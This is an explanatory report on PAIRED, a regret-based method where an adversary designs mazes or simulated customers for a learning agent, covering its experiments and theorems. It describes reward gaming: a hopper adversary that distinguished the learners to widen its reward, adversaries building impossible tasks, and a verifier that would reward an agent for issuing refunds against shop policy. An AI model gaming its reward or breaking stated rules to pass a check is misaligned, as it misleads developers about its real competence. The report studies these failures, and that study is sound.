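# Protagonist–antagonist regret: training task-making adversaries on the gap between two learners

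## Letting an adversary choose the training tasks

Protagonist–antagonist regret is a way of scoring a program that makes up training tasks for another program. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* as the core of a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). PAIRED is a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. What the program learns depends heavily on its training tasks, and writing them by hand is slow and still misses cases. A developer can have a second program make the tasks, but must then decide what to reward that program for. Rewarding it when the learner fails is the obvious choice but works badly, as the example of a small maze shows.

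### A maze with movable walls

The learner, called an agent, receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. The return on a task is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. Training changes the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

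The main test bed of Dennis and colleagues is a 15×15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 squares inside. The agent has to find a goal square. It sees a 5×5 patch of the grid and knows which way it faces. It gets a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T if it reaches the goal on step M of the T steps allowed, and nothing if it never does. With T = 250 and a discount factor of 0.995, reaching the goal on step 20 gives a return of about 0.84, compared with about 0.39 on step 100.

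Every maze has the same rules of movement and reward, but the agent's starting square, the goal and up to fifty walls can go anywhere. These positions are the environment's free parameters, and one full setting of them is a task (papers also say "level" or "environment"). Unsupervised environment design (UED) means generating such settings automatically to give the agent a useful range of training tasks.

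### Random walls and hostile walls

The simplest way to fill in the parameters is to draw them at random, which roboticists call domain randomization. It has worked fairly well, but it ignores what the agent can already do and almost never produces structure. If fifty walls land at random on the 167 squares that the start and the goal leave free, a particular unbroken row of ten walls appears in about one in 350,000 mazes. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) trained an agent on random mazes and then placed it in Four Rooms, a layout where a few straight walls with gaps divide the grid. A person would find this maze trivial, but the agent could not reach the goal because training among scattered blocks had never taught it to walk around a wall.

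The alternative is to let a second learner set the parameters. This report calls it the adversary; papers also call it the "teacher", "generator" or "designer". In the maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the walls one at a time. The simplest version, the minimax adversary, is rewarded with the negative of the agent's return. One advantage is that no human has to notice the agent's weaknesses first. If the agent handles open ground well and dead ends badly, the adversary will learn to build dead ends.

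However, the adversary has fifty walls, and it needs only four to seal off a goal square, or two if the goal is in a corner. Once the goal is sealed, the agent's return is zero, the lowest possible in this maze, so the adversary has nothing further to learn. The agent can't learn either, because every route earns zero, which gives training no basis for making one action more likely than another. In experiments by Dennis and colleagues, agents trained against such an adversary ended up solving mazes about as short as those solved by agents trained on random mazes.

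The same problem arises even without learning. Dennis and colleagues match each way of filling in the parameters to an old rule for deciding under ignorance. Random sampling corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. The minimax adversary corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which ranks a policy by its worst case. If even one possible maze is sealed, every policy scores zero in its worst case, so maximin ranks an excellent navigator equal to an agent that spins on the spot.

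A developer can use a path-finding routine to check whether a maze's goal is reachable and discard the mazes where it isn't. Most tasks worth training on have no such routine. Dennis and colleagues propose rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret, which is the best return any available policy could earn on a task minus the return the agent earns. A maze with an unreachable goal has zero regret, because no policy could have done better than the agent.

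### A simulated customer as a task

Language models that act for people, for example by looking up orders or changing bookings, also need practice, and much of the difficulty in their work comes from the people they deal with. Developers therefore use user simulators, which are language models that play a user with a goal. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version for testing. One language model acts as a support agent, with tools that read and write a shop's database and a written policy for using them. A second model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she will choose whichever saves more money. The instruction also describes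 her as in debt, sad and very brief.

When the conversation ends, a short program called a verifier decides whether the agent succeeded. It compares the final database with the one correct outcome (for Mei Davis, a single return of the water bottle) and checks that the agent's messages contain the two sums she asked about. The agent can reach that outcome by any route. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation and notes that it ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

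A customer like this is a task in the same sense as a maze, but its free parameters are text. This report calls that text the user specification. It sets out the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, what the customer discloses and when, and the customer's temperament. An agent's score can depend a good deal on which model plays the user. When *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept one GPT-5.5 agent fixed and swapped only the model playing the user, the agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Researchers now also use simulated users to train agents. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets aside 2,651 travel-planning scenarios for training, and *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several earlier systems that use reinforcement learning to train agents in conversation with a simulated person.

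From here on, the running example is a smaller shop. Its support agent can look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer. Its policy allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery. This rule is only in the policy text. The refund tool does not check dates, but it returns an error if the order number is not in the database. (The tools in τ-bench similarly enforce some rules in code and leave others to the agent.) An ordinary task might involve a mildly annoyed customer whose kettle arrived cracked twelve days ago. She wants her money back and gives the order number when asked. The verifier accepts the final database if that order has a refund and nothing else has changed.

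Suppose an adversary writes the customers, including the outcome that the verifier will accept, and is rewarded when the agent fails. Some of these customers will be useful, such as one who mixes up two orders or switches from a refund to an exchange halfway through. But it is easier for the adversary to write a customer who asks for a refund on an order that does not exist, and to have the verifier accept only a database that shows the refund. The tool returns an error every time, so the agent always fails and the adversary gets the maximum reward, as it did with the sealed maze. A developer can easily block each trick once somebody has thought of it, in this case by checking that the order exists, but the adversary could then move on to another, such as a customer who ends the conversation in her first message.

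Yao and colleagues dealt with the problem by hand. They ran each retail task more than forty times and inspected every task with zero or low success. This is not feasible when an adversary produces thousands of customers.

People already reward simulated customers for the agent's failure, though for testing. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for instructions that make a customer harder to serve. They leave the benchmark's customer goal and verifier unchanged, so their adversary controls only the manner of the conversation. Even so, they had to subtract a penalty whenever a language-model judge rules the conversation invalid. When they cut the penalty's weight from 10 to 2 on a set of booking tasks, the agent's chance of succeeding four times out of four fell from 0.42 to 0.34, and the share of conversations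 that passed the validity check at the first attempt fell from 0.98 to 0.90. This shift is in the direction one would expect from the maze, but it is modest, it comes from one agent on one benchmark, and they never removed the penalty altogether.

### What "impossible" means

A task is impossible when no policy available to the agent can succeed on it. Let Π be the set of available policies, and let p(π, θ) be the probability that the verifier accepts the outcome when policy π attempts task θ. Task θ is impossible if p(π, θ) = 0 for every π in Π. The agent's tools, observations and time limit determine Π, so changing any of them can change whether a task is impossible. Impossibility also depends on the verifier. The task with the customer whose order doesn't exist would be possible if the verifier accepted an unchanged database and a message explaining that the shop has no such order.

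The definition is strict, which will cause trouble later. Suppose a customer has a real order but never gives its number, and the shop's agent can find orders only by number. Π still contains a policy that succeeds by happening to type the correct number, even though the task looks impossible. With seven-digit order numbers, as in τ-bench, a blind guess has a nonzero chance of one in ten million of being right.

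Much of the literature uses "impossible" to describe a request that the agent ought to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to τ-bench tasks in which a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a category of "impossible" tasks, on which the agent earns full reward if it recognises that the request cannot go through and tells the user so. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains user simulators, requires an "infeasible" request to conflict with a stated policy. All of these tasks are possible under the definition above, because an agent that refuses correctly will succeed. Some are even too easy. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the database is unchanged whether the agent refuses carefully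 or does nothing.

In the running example, the forbidden request comes from a customer whose kettle arrived 45 days ago. If the verifier accepts an unchanged database plus a clear refusal, the task is sound and an agent should practise it. If the adversary has set the verifier to accept only a refund, an agent can still succeed by breaking the shop's rule, because the refund tool does not check dates. I think this is worse than an impossible task, which only wastes practice.

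Realism is another separate matter. The judge used by Sharma and colleagues checks whether the customer sounds natural, stays consistent, lets the task progress, avoids excessive repetition and pursues the goal. A further check covers whether the customer has supplied the information the agent needs. A customer who reports her cracked kettle in rhyming couplets might not sound natural, but the agent could still refund her. Real people also write to the wrong shop about orders it never took. *MIMESIS* includes refusal to answer clarifying questions among thirteen behaviours that it treats as realistic, based on patterns in an existing dataset. A filter for realistic customers will therefore accept some whom the agent cannot help and reject some whom it could.

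In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between an impossible task and one that is too hard for now, because every recorded attempt fails in both cases. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited 125 computer tasks on which no agent had ever honestly succeeded. For 78 of them, the task author's reference solution ran and passed, with no sign that faulty infrastructure or a loophole in the verifier explained the result. Those tasks appear to be possible, though for 53 of them the evidence is a single recorded run. For another 14, the reference solution failed. In 8, infrastructure faults accounted for at least half of the failures, 4 could be passed only by cheating the verifier, and the remaining 21 could not be classified from the records. Even the 14 are not proven impossible, since some other solution might work.

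A single honest success shows that a task is possible, but a task may still be possible after any number of failures. In the audit, agents failed all 33 attempts at the iron-codex task, and the evidence that it can be done is a solution someone had already written. An adversary that invents a new customer has no such solution, so showing that the customer can be served requires other evidence.

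## The PAIRED game: two learners and a task-making adversary

Rewarding an adversary based on regret depends on the best return that any available policy could earn on each new maze, which nobody knows. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, works around this by training three neural networks side by side. The adversary builds the mazes. The protagonist is the agent that the developer actually wants. The antagonist is another agent that attempts the same mazes, and PAIRED uses its return in place of the unknown best return.

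The protagonist and the antagonist have the same design, including a memory of what each has seen so far. Both start with random weights, so at first they wander aimlessly. The antagonist is so called because it is allied with the adversary. The two share a reward, which grows as the protagonist does worse relative to the antagonist.

### One round of training

Training repeats the same round many thousands of times. In each round, the adversary first builds a maze, placing one object per move. Before every move it observes the whole current grid, the number of moves made so far and a list of fifty random numbers. These numbers change from maze to maze, so one policy can produce many different mazes. A wall placed on an occupied square has no effect, so the adversary can use fewer than its fifty walls. It doesn't observe the two learners and learns about their weaknesses only through its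 reward.

The protagonist then attempts the maze, and the program records its return. The antagonist attempts the same maze from the same starting square, and the program records its return too. Neither learner sees what the other did. If θ stands for the maze, π^P for the protagonist's policy, π^A for the antagonist's and U^θ(π) for the return of policy π on maze θ, the program computes

REGRET^θ(π^P, π^A) = U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P).

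Dennis and colleagues call this quantity regret, which it would be if the antagonist played every maze perfectly. In PAIRED the antagonist is still learning, so "estimated gap" is more accurate.

Finally, all three networks learn from the result. In the published algorithm, the adversary and the antagonist each receive the gap as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus the gap. Each network updates its policy to make well-rewarded choices more likely, and the adversary builds the next maze. In practice, thirty copies of the game run in parallel, and each update uses the whole batch. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, though PAIRED would work with others.

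The adversary and the antagonist gain whatever the protagonist loses, and the theorems about PAIRED depend on this. Although the two learners have opposed rewards, both are trying to solve the maze. Once the maze exists, neither can affect the other's return, so the antagonist can widen the gap only by reaching the goal more quickly or more often, and the protagonist can narrow it only in the same way. Only the adversary can change both returns at once, by choosing a maze that suits one learner and not the other.

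The protagonist also never sees the route the antagonist took, so it has to find its own by trial and error. The antagonist affects the protagonist's training only through the choice of mazes.

### Estimating the gap from a few attempts

During training both learners pick their actions partly at random, so one attempt says little about how good either of them is. Dennis and colleagues therefore have each learner attempt the same maze several times. They take the antagonist's best return and subtract the protagonist's average return. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, write this out for M attempts by each learner:

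estimated gap = max(R₁^A, …, R_M^A) − (R₁^P + … + R_M^P)/M.

Here R₁^A is the antagonist's return on its first attempt, R₁^P is the protagonist's, and so on.

Suppose each learner gets four attempts at a maze, and reaching the goal on step M earns 1 − 0.9M/T, with T = 250. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting. The antagonist reaches the goal on step 50 in one attempt, earning 0.82, and on step 150 in another, earning 0.46. It fails twice. The protagonist reaches the goal once, on step 150, and fails three times. The antagonist's best return is 0.82 and the protagonist's average is 0.115, so the estimated gap is 0.705. Using the antagonist's average instead of its best return would give a gap of only 0.205.

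The asymmetry makes sense because one success is enough to establish what is possible on this maze, which the antagonist's return is meant to measure, whereas the protagonist's return is meant to measure how well the agent copes, and a lucky run among three failures should not count as coping. Dennis and colleagues found that this version reduces noise and rewards the adversary more accurately for mazes that are hard but solvable. It also introduces a bias, because the best of several noisy attempts tends to exceed the average even when the two learners are equally good.

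Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) still use the same best-minus-average estimate in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, which tests PAIRED on simulated four-legged robots. They note that PAIRED ran twice as much simulation as its competitors, because they allowed every method the same number of training steps but did not count the antagonist's.

### Which maze pays the adversary most

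The table below compares what four mazes would pay an adversary under the minimax rule and under PAIRED. The returns again leave out discounting.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Minimax adversary earns | PAIRED adversary earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 50 steps away, both reach it | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Goal 50 steps away, protagonist fails | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
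| Goal 150 steps away, protagonist fails | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary gets the same reward for all three mazes that the protagonist fails, including the sealed one. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no more reward for a sealed maze than for one that both learners solve equally well. More attempts at the sealed maze do not raise this reward, because every attempt scores zero.

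In the middle rows, the protagonist fails both mazes, but the adversary earns almost twice as much reward from the easier one. A learner's reward falls with every step it takes, so the antagonist earns more on the short maze, and because the protagonist earns nothing on either, the gap is larger there too. With discounting, the gap is about 0.64 on the short maze and 0.22 on the long one, a ratio of almost three to one.

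Jaques and Dennis describe an idealised case in which the antagonist is perfect and the protagonist scores zero on everything. The gap then depends only on how quickly a maze can be solved, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze it can build. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze as fast as the antagonist, the adversary gets no reward from it and has to look for a slightly harder one. Over many rounds, this produces a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, without anyone having to specify the difficulty in advance. Dennis and colleagues compare it to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can manage.

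The preference for easy mazes also helps the protagonist learn. If the goal is only a few turns beyond what the protagonist can handle, the protagonist will sometimes reach it by luck, and PPO can then reinforce the actions that led there.

The argument depends on the reward for speed. In the refund shop, the verifier only accepts or rejects the final database. If that counts as 1 or 0, the adversary gets a reward of 1 for any customer with whom the protagonist fails and the antagonist succeeds at least once, whether the customer is easy or very difficult. The adversary still has some incentive to choose easy tasks, because a half-trained antagonist succeeds at them more often. Early in maze training, for example, two agents that wander at random can only reach nearby goals, so a maze with a distant goal would usually give the adversary no reward. This incentive weakens as the antagonist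 improves, but the speed bonus continues to favour easy tasks.

Even with the speed bonus, "the easiest task that the protagonist fails" is a simplification. Suppose the antagonist reaches the goal on step 20 and the protagonist always reaches it on step 220. The gap is 0.928 − 0.208 = 0.72, which is more than the adversary earns from the 150-step maze that the protagonist never solves. The adversary is therefore also rewarded for building mazes that expose slow, roundabout search. This seems desirable in a maze, where faster routes are better.

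The adversary would now get a reward of 0 for the customer who wants a refund on an order that does not exist, because the refund tool returns an error to both learners and the verifier rejects both attempts. It could get the full reward of 1 for a customer who switches from a refund to an exchange halfway through, if the antagonist follows the change and the protagonist does not.

### What happened in the mazes

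Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED on the 15×15 grid with random sampling, a minimax adversary that had the same design as PAIRED's but no antagonist, and a population version of minimax training. The population version had three adversaries and three agents, matched at random for each episode. It was their nearest equivalent to POET, an earlier method that evolves obstacle courses and walking agents together. They trained each method five times from different random seeds.

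They first checked whether the mazes became harder during training. For each method they tracked the number of walls, the distance from start to goal and the length of the shortest route, recorded as zero when no route existed. They also tracked the length of the shortest route in the mazes the agent had solved. This last measure is the most informative, because an adversary can build a maze with a long route without the agent learning anything from it.

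Under PAIRED, the mazes began with few walls and short routes and became more complicated as the learners improved. The average solved route reached about 15 steps, compared with only about 2 under a different adversary design whose first mazes were mostly impossible. Random sampling doesn't adapt to the learners, so its mazes stayed at the same level throughout. Solved routes under minimax training stayed about as short as those under random sampling, with or without a population.

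The second test was zero-shot transfer, which means placing the trained agent in mazes it has never seen and allowing it no further practice. There were six test mazes. Two of them only changed the number of walls. The third was the Four Rooms layout, and the other three, called 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were much harder layouts that a person had designed. Each of the five trained agents per method had ten attempts at each maze. The two hardest gave these results:

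| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All the methods did well when only the number of walls changed, although minimax was clearly weaker with fifty walls. PAIRED's lead grew as the layouts became harder. Dennis and colleagues explain this by the similarity between the adversary's constructions and the corridors of a real maze when seen through a 5×5 window, even though the adversary was given no description of a maze.

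Each percentage comes from only fifty attempts, made by five trained agents, so 18% is nine successes. The choice of settings also slightly favoured PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues searched the shared settings equally for PAIRED and minimax, but PAIRED had a few additional options. They did use separate validation mazes, including a different labyrinth and a different maze, to choose the settings for the transfer test.

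A bigger problem is that the comparison with random sampling was uneven. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) report in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the random mazes in the original experiment had a budget of only 25 walls, while PAIRED's adversary had 50. When they gave both methods 50, random sampling did better than PAIRED. After about 500 million training steps, agents trained on these denser random mazes solved almost all the test mazes. Fifty random walls evidently produce enough dead ends and detours to teach an agent to navigate, even though a particular long wall almost never appears by chance.

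Jiang and colleagues then made the task harder by limiting every method to 25 walls, and trained each method ten times for 250 million steps. The agents' returns over eight test mazes averaged 0.4 for random sampling, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for minimax. PAIRED may have suffered from the shorter training, since the original experiment ran for 3 billion steps. Still, the two papers together support a narrower claim than the first paper made, which is that an adversary rewarded for the gap between the two learners trains a better agent than one rewarded for the agent's failure. These mazes provide no good evidence that it trains a better agent than random walls do.

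The training curves in the second paper show the mechanism at work. The antagonist earns more than the protagonist, as intended, and the adversary's reward follows a mild cycle. It drops as the protagonist catches up on the current kind of maze, then recovers when the adversary finds a new kind that widens the gap between the two learners.

Other methods have since outperformed PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues found that methods which store useful random mazes and replay them needed well under 250 million steps to beat the score PAIRED reached after 3 billion. Gilewicz and colleagues found that plain PAIRED was significantly worse than the best method on four of the five robots they tested. On the fifth, Spot, all fourteen methods finished within 3.8 percentage points of one another on the main set of random terrains. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still describes PAIRED as the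 first principled approach to the problem.

### The hopper

Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a task that the adversary can influence while the agent is acting, unlike a maze, which is complete before either learner enters it. The agent was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward by applying torque (turning force) to its joints. At every time step, the adversary added its own torques to the same joints, so a task in this setting is a sequence of disturbances.

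Learning would be hopeless if the adversary were as strong as the robot from the start, so Dennis and colleagues introduced the adversary gradually. The agents first trained for 100 iterations with no adversary. Over the next 300, the limit on the adversary's torques rose from a tenth of the robot's strength to its full strength. Training then continued with no further restriction.

Once the minimax adversary had its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training, the equivalent of the sealed goal. The PAIRED adversary was allowed the same strength but kept the task feasible, because both learners received the same torques and it would have earned nothing by knocking both of them over. When Dennis and colleagues later changed the robot's mass and friction, the agents trained with minimax performed poorly, and those trained with PAIRED coped better.

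The minimax adversary would have needed careful limits on its strength to be useful at all. The clearest practical advantage of PAIRED in the experiment is that developers have one fewer limit to tune by hand. In a complicated environment, it may be hard to know where to set that limit.

But the experiment worked only when the adversary could see nothing except the current time step. It could not react to the robot's position or movement, and had to apply the same sequence of torques to both learners. An earlier attempt without this restriction had failed, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning. In that version, the adversary changed the resistance of a joint during the episode. It appeared to tell the two learners apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making things easier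 for the antagonist.

This widens the gap effectively but teaches the protagonist nothing useful. The researchers never established how the adversary recognised the learners. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two had begun to move differently, so the robot's current state showed which of them was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. In the published design, the adversary does not have this information.

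The subtraction therefore makes sense only if both learners face the same task. In the maze they always do, because the walls are in place before either learner moves. But when the adversary can respond to what a learner does, as a simulated customer does with every message, the two learners can end up facing different tasks.

### Choices about rewards and learners

An anonymous peer reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues complained that it said too little about how to train the two learners. There were many ways to do it, and the reviewer saw little reason to expect the antagonist to outperform the protagonist. The published appendix compares several alternatives, all in the mazes.

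The learners could receive either the gap as their reward, as specified in the algorithm, or the maze's ordinary reward. In principle, the choice should make no difference to what they learn, because a learner's own choices don't affect the other learner's return, and subtracting a fixed number from every outcome leaves the best policy unchanged.

In practice, subtracting the other learner's best return all at the end of an episode causes trouble. Suppose that return is 0.82 and this learner reaches the goal on step 150, which is worth 0.46. It then receives −0.36 at the moment it succeeds. Failing would have been worse, at −0.82, but an agent that has rarely seen the alternative may learn that reaching the goal is bad. Dennis and colleagues therefore divided the other learner's best return by T and subtracted the result, here about 0.003, from the reward at every step. Reaching the goal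 then still brings a clear gain, and reaching it sooner avoids the remaining deductions.

Even with this correction, learners that received the ordinary reward learned to solve more complex mazes. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the gap is too noisy a reward. It varies with the other learner's luck, and a learner that cannot see the other cannot tell why its own reward has changed. The results on transfer were less clear-cut. The agents behind the 40% and 18% figures had trained on the gap, because that setting did best on the validation mazes, so the paper's two main results come from different versions of PAIRED. When Jiang and colleagues described the method a year later, with Dennis as joint first author, both learners maximised their ordinary returns and only the adversary received the gap.

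That later version strengthens the reviewer's doubt. If both learners have the same design, the same mazes and the same kind of reward, then one of them is the antagonist only because the program adds its return and subtracts the other's when computing the adversary's reward.

Dennis and colleagues also tried replacing negative gaps, where the protagonist's average beats the antagonist's best attempt, with zero. They expected this floor to make the adversary's reward less noisy, and the best settings for both the complexity test and the transfer test included it. The floor may have had another benefit that they do not discuss. Without it, the adversary gets a negative reward for a maze on which the protagonist wins and zero for a maze whose goal is sealed off, so an adversary with a weak antagonist does better by sealing the goal. With the floor, both mazes give zero reward, so the adversary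 no longer gains by sealing the goal, although nothing steers it away from doing so either.

The last set of alternatives changed the antagonist. A single antagonist might get stuck with a mediocre strategy and stop improving, and the adversary could then no longer earn more reward by building harder mazes. One remedy was to train a population of K agents, each of which attempted every maze once. The estimated gap was the best return in the population minus the population's average. Several adversaries took turns building the mazes. A version that needed less compute, Flexible PAIRED, used one adversary and two agents, and whichever agent did better on a maze counted as the antagonist for that maze.

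With two agents whose returns are a and b, the population formula reduces to max(a, b) − (a + b)/2, which is half the absolute difference between them. The adversary's reward would depend on the size of this difference and not on which agent the maze defeats, so neither agent would be its fixed ally or target.

Both alternatives did worse than ordinary PAIRED on the complexity of solved mazes and on transfer, although they still beat minimax training and random sampling on the hard test mazes. Dennis and colleagues think this is because an adversary can coordinate with an antagonist only if the antagonist stays the same from one maze to the next. That is plausible, and one of their theorems assumes such coordination. But the population version also changed the number of attempts each agent made and the number of adversaries, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The researchers ask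 for tests in other settings.

Jaques and Dennis present results from Gur and colleagues for two flexible versions of PAIRED, tested on filling in forms and navigating websites. Agents trained with the improved method succeeded on 75% of standard web tasks, about four times the rate of the strongest competing curriculum. Letting the better agent serve as the antagonist may have been a poor choice for mazes, but it did not prevent good results on web tasks.

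## What minimax regret guarantees about solvable tasks

The experimental record of PAIRED is mixed, so much of the case for it rests on theory. Dennis and colleagues prove several theorems that connect the method to minimax regret, a decision rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret over all tasks is smallest. Under certain conditions, that policy succeeds on every task where success is possible. The theorems are about the protagonist's policy and guarantee much less about the tasks the adversary generates.

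### Two small games

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the rule with two games in which scores from 75 to 100 count as success and scores from −1 to 0 count as failure. The first game has two tasks and two policies.

| Policy | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 1 |

No policy can succeed on task 2, where the best available score is 0. Wald's maximin rule selects policy A because its worst score is 0 and policy B's is −1, even though A never succeeds on any task. Minimax regret selects B because A falls 100 short of the best available score on task 1, while B falls only 1 short on task 2, so the impossible task hardly affects the choice.

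The second game has five tasks and six policies. One steady policy scores 75 on every task. The other five are specialists, each of which scores 100 on four tasks and 0 on a different fifth task. Maximising the average score over random tasks would select a specialist, because each specialist averages 80. Changing how often each task appears would still favour a specialist, because the five specialists' average score is 80 under any mix, so at least one of them scores 80 or more. But every specialist has a regret of 100 on the task it fails, while the steady policy's regret is 25 on every task. Minimax regret therefore selects the steady policy, which is the only one that never fails a task.

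### The conditions for success

Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues generalises these examples. It has three premises:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The spread within each class is smaller than the distance between the classes, so that S_max − S_min and F_max − F_min are both less than S_min − F_max.
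- There is a single policy that succeeds on every task where any policy can succeed.

If all three hold, minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

Let C be the distance between the classes. A policy that fails a possible task has a regret of at least C there, because some other policy would have earned at least S_min and this one earned at most F_max. The policy from the third premise succeeds on every possible task, so its regret there is at most the spread among successes. On an impossible task, its regret is at most the spread among failures. Both spreads are less than C, so its largest regret is also less than C. The minimax regret policy's largest regret is at least as low, so it cannot fail a possible task.

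The refund shop's verifier easily meets the first two premises, because its rewards of 1 and 0 leave no spread within either class.

The maze reward does not meet this condition, so Theorem 1 does not cover the mazes in which Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal on its first step earns 0.996 and one that reaches it on step 250 earns 0.1, a spread of almost 0.9, while the worst success is only 0.1 better than failure. As in the earlier example of the 220-step route to a nearby goal, a slow success can produce more regret than failing a maze with a distant goal. Minimax regret could therefore prefer an agent that gives up on distant goals to one that reaches every goal slowly. Reducing the speed penalty from 0.9 to below 0.5 would fix this, but only without discounting. A discount factor of 0.995 multiplies a reward on step 250 by about 0.29,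 which is enough to make the spread too wide even with no speed penalty.

The third premise is the most demanding. It requires a single policy that solves all the tasks, not just a separate policy for each. Suppose two customers write identical messages, but the verifier accepts only a refund for one and only an exchange for the other. Each task can be solved on its own, but no agent can reliably solve both. When the premise fails, the theorem doesn't apply, even to the shop's other customers.

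### From the decision rule to the training game

Theorem 1 describes what minimax regret would choose, and Theorem 2 gives conditions under which PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax regret policy. Theorem 2 assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three networks could gain by changing its own strategy alone, and that the antagonist and the adversary could not gain by changing their strategies together.

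The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player, who picks both a task and a policy for attempting it. This player gains what the protagonist loses, so the game is two-player and zero-sum, and the minimax theorem applies. In equilibrium, the protagonist minimizes its largest possible loss. That loss is largest when the other player picks the worst task for the protagonist and the best policy for that task, and the gap between the learners is then the protagonist's true regret.

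The two theorems can't always be combined, because the equilibrium of a zero-sum game often requires players to choose at random, and Theorem 1 holds only for policies that don't. If the protagonist picked one of the five specialists by an even random draw before each attempt, its expected score would be 80 on every task. Its largest regret would be 20, lower than the steady policy's 25, but it would fail one attempt in five. The steady policy can't be part of any equilibrium in this game, because whatever mix of tasks the adversary chose, some specialist would score at least 80 on it, and the protagonist would gain by switching. The protagonist's only equilibrium strategy is the even draw.

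Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) summarise the theory in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* as a guarantee that, at equilibrium, the learner can solve all solvable tasks. In the game of specialists, this is true only in the weak sense that the learner solves each task four times out of five.

This difficulty does not arise if the verifier awards only 1 or 0 and one agent always succeeds on every solvable task. That agent has zero regret on every task, so the minimax regret is zero, and any policy that achieves it, random or not, must also always succeed on every solvable task.

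Real training stops short of an exact equilibrium, and the guarantee weakens gradually as it does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn to competently pursue the wrong goal, such as a mouse that runs to the corner where the cheese usually was. The paper assumes that the adversary's reward is exact regret and that the agent can observe the whole task. It shows that if the agent is within ε of its best response and the adversary within δ of its own, the agent's average return is within ε + δ of the best possible on any mix of tasks. In the shop, a combined error of 0.05 would mean a success rate at most five percentage points below the best achievable, whatever the mix of customers. No theorem shows that training will get that close, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several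 agents may not converge.

### When the antagonist and adversary do not coordinate

It is a strong assumption that the antagonist and the adversary could not gain by changing together, because PAIRED updates them separately. The adversary gains nothing by building a new kind of maze that the antagonist can't solve yet, and the antagonist can't learn to solve mazes that the adversary never builds.

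Theorem 10 does not need this assumption. In any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, including tasks that the adversary never generates. The protagonist could copy the antagonist's policy, so at equilibrium the gap on the current task cannot be positive. If the gap were positive on some other task, the adversary would switch to that task.

This guarantee compares the protagonist with the antagonist, not with the best available policy, so it is weak when the antagonist is weak. Suppose both learners spin on the spot and the adversary builds only mazes with a sealed goal. Neither learner can improve its score by learning to navigate, because the goal is unreachable. The adversary gains nothing by opening the maze, because both learners would still spin. All three networks are therefore in equilibrium, and the theorem's conclusion holds because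 both learners score zero on every maze. This equilibrium depends on the goal being sealed, since in an open maze the antagonist could gain by learning to reach it.

Theorem 2 excludes this case because the antagonist and the adversary could gain if the antagonist learned to navigate and the adversary opened the maze at the same time. But they might never make that joint change if they are updated separately. Something similar may have happened with the adversary design whose first mazes were mostly impossible. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the learners could not learn from those mazes, so the adversary received no useful reward to improve from.

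Dennis and colleagues take Theorem 10 as a reason to strengthen the antagonist. If the antagonist were optimal on every task, the protagonist would have to be optimal too. They tried unsuccessfully to strengthen the antagonist with the population versions of PAIRED.

### What the theorems imply about the generated tasks

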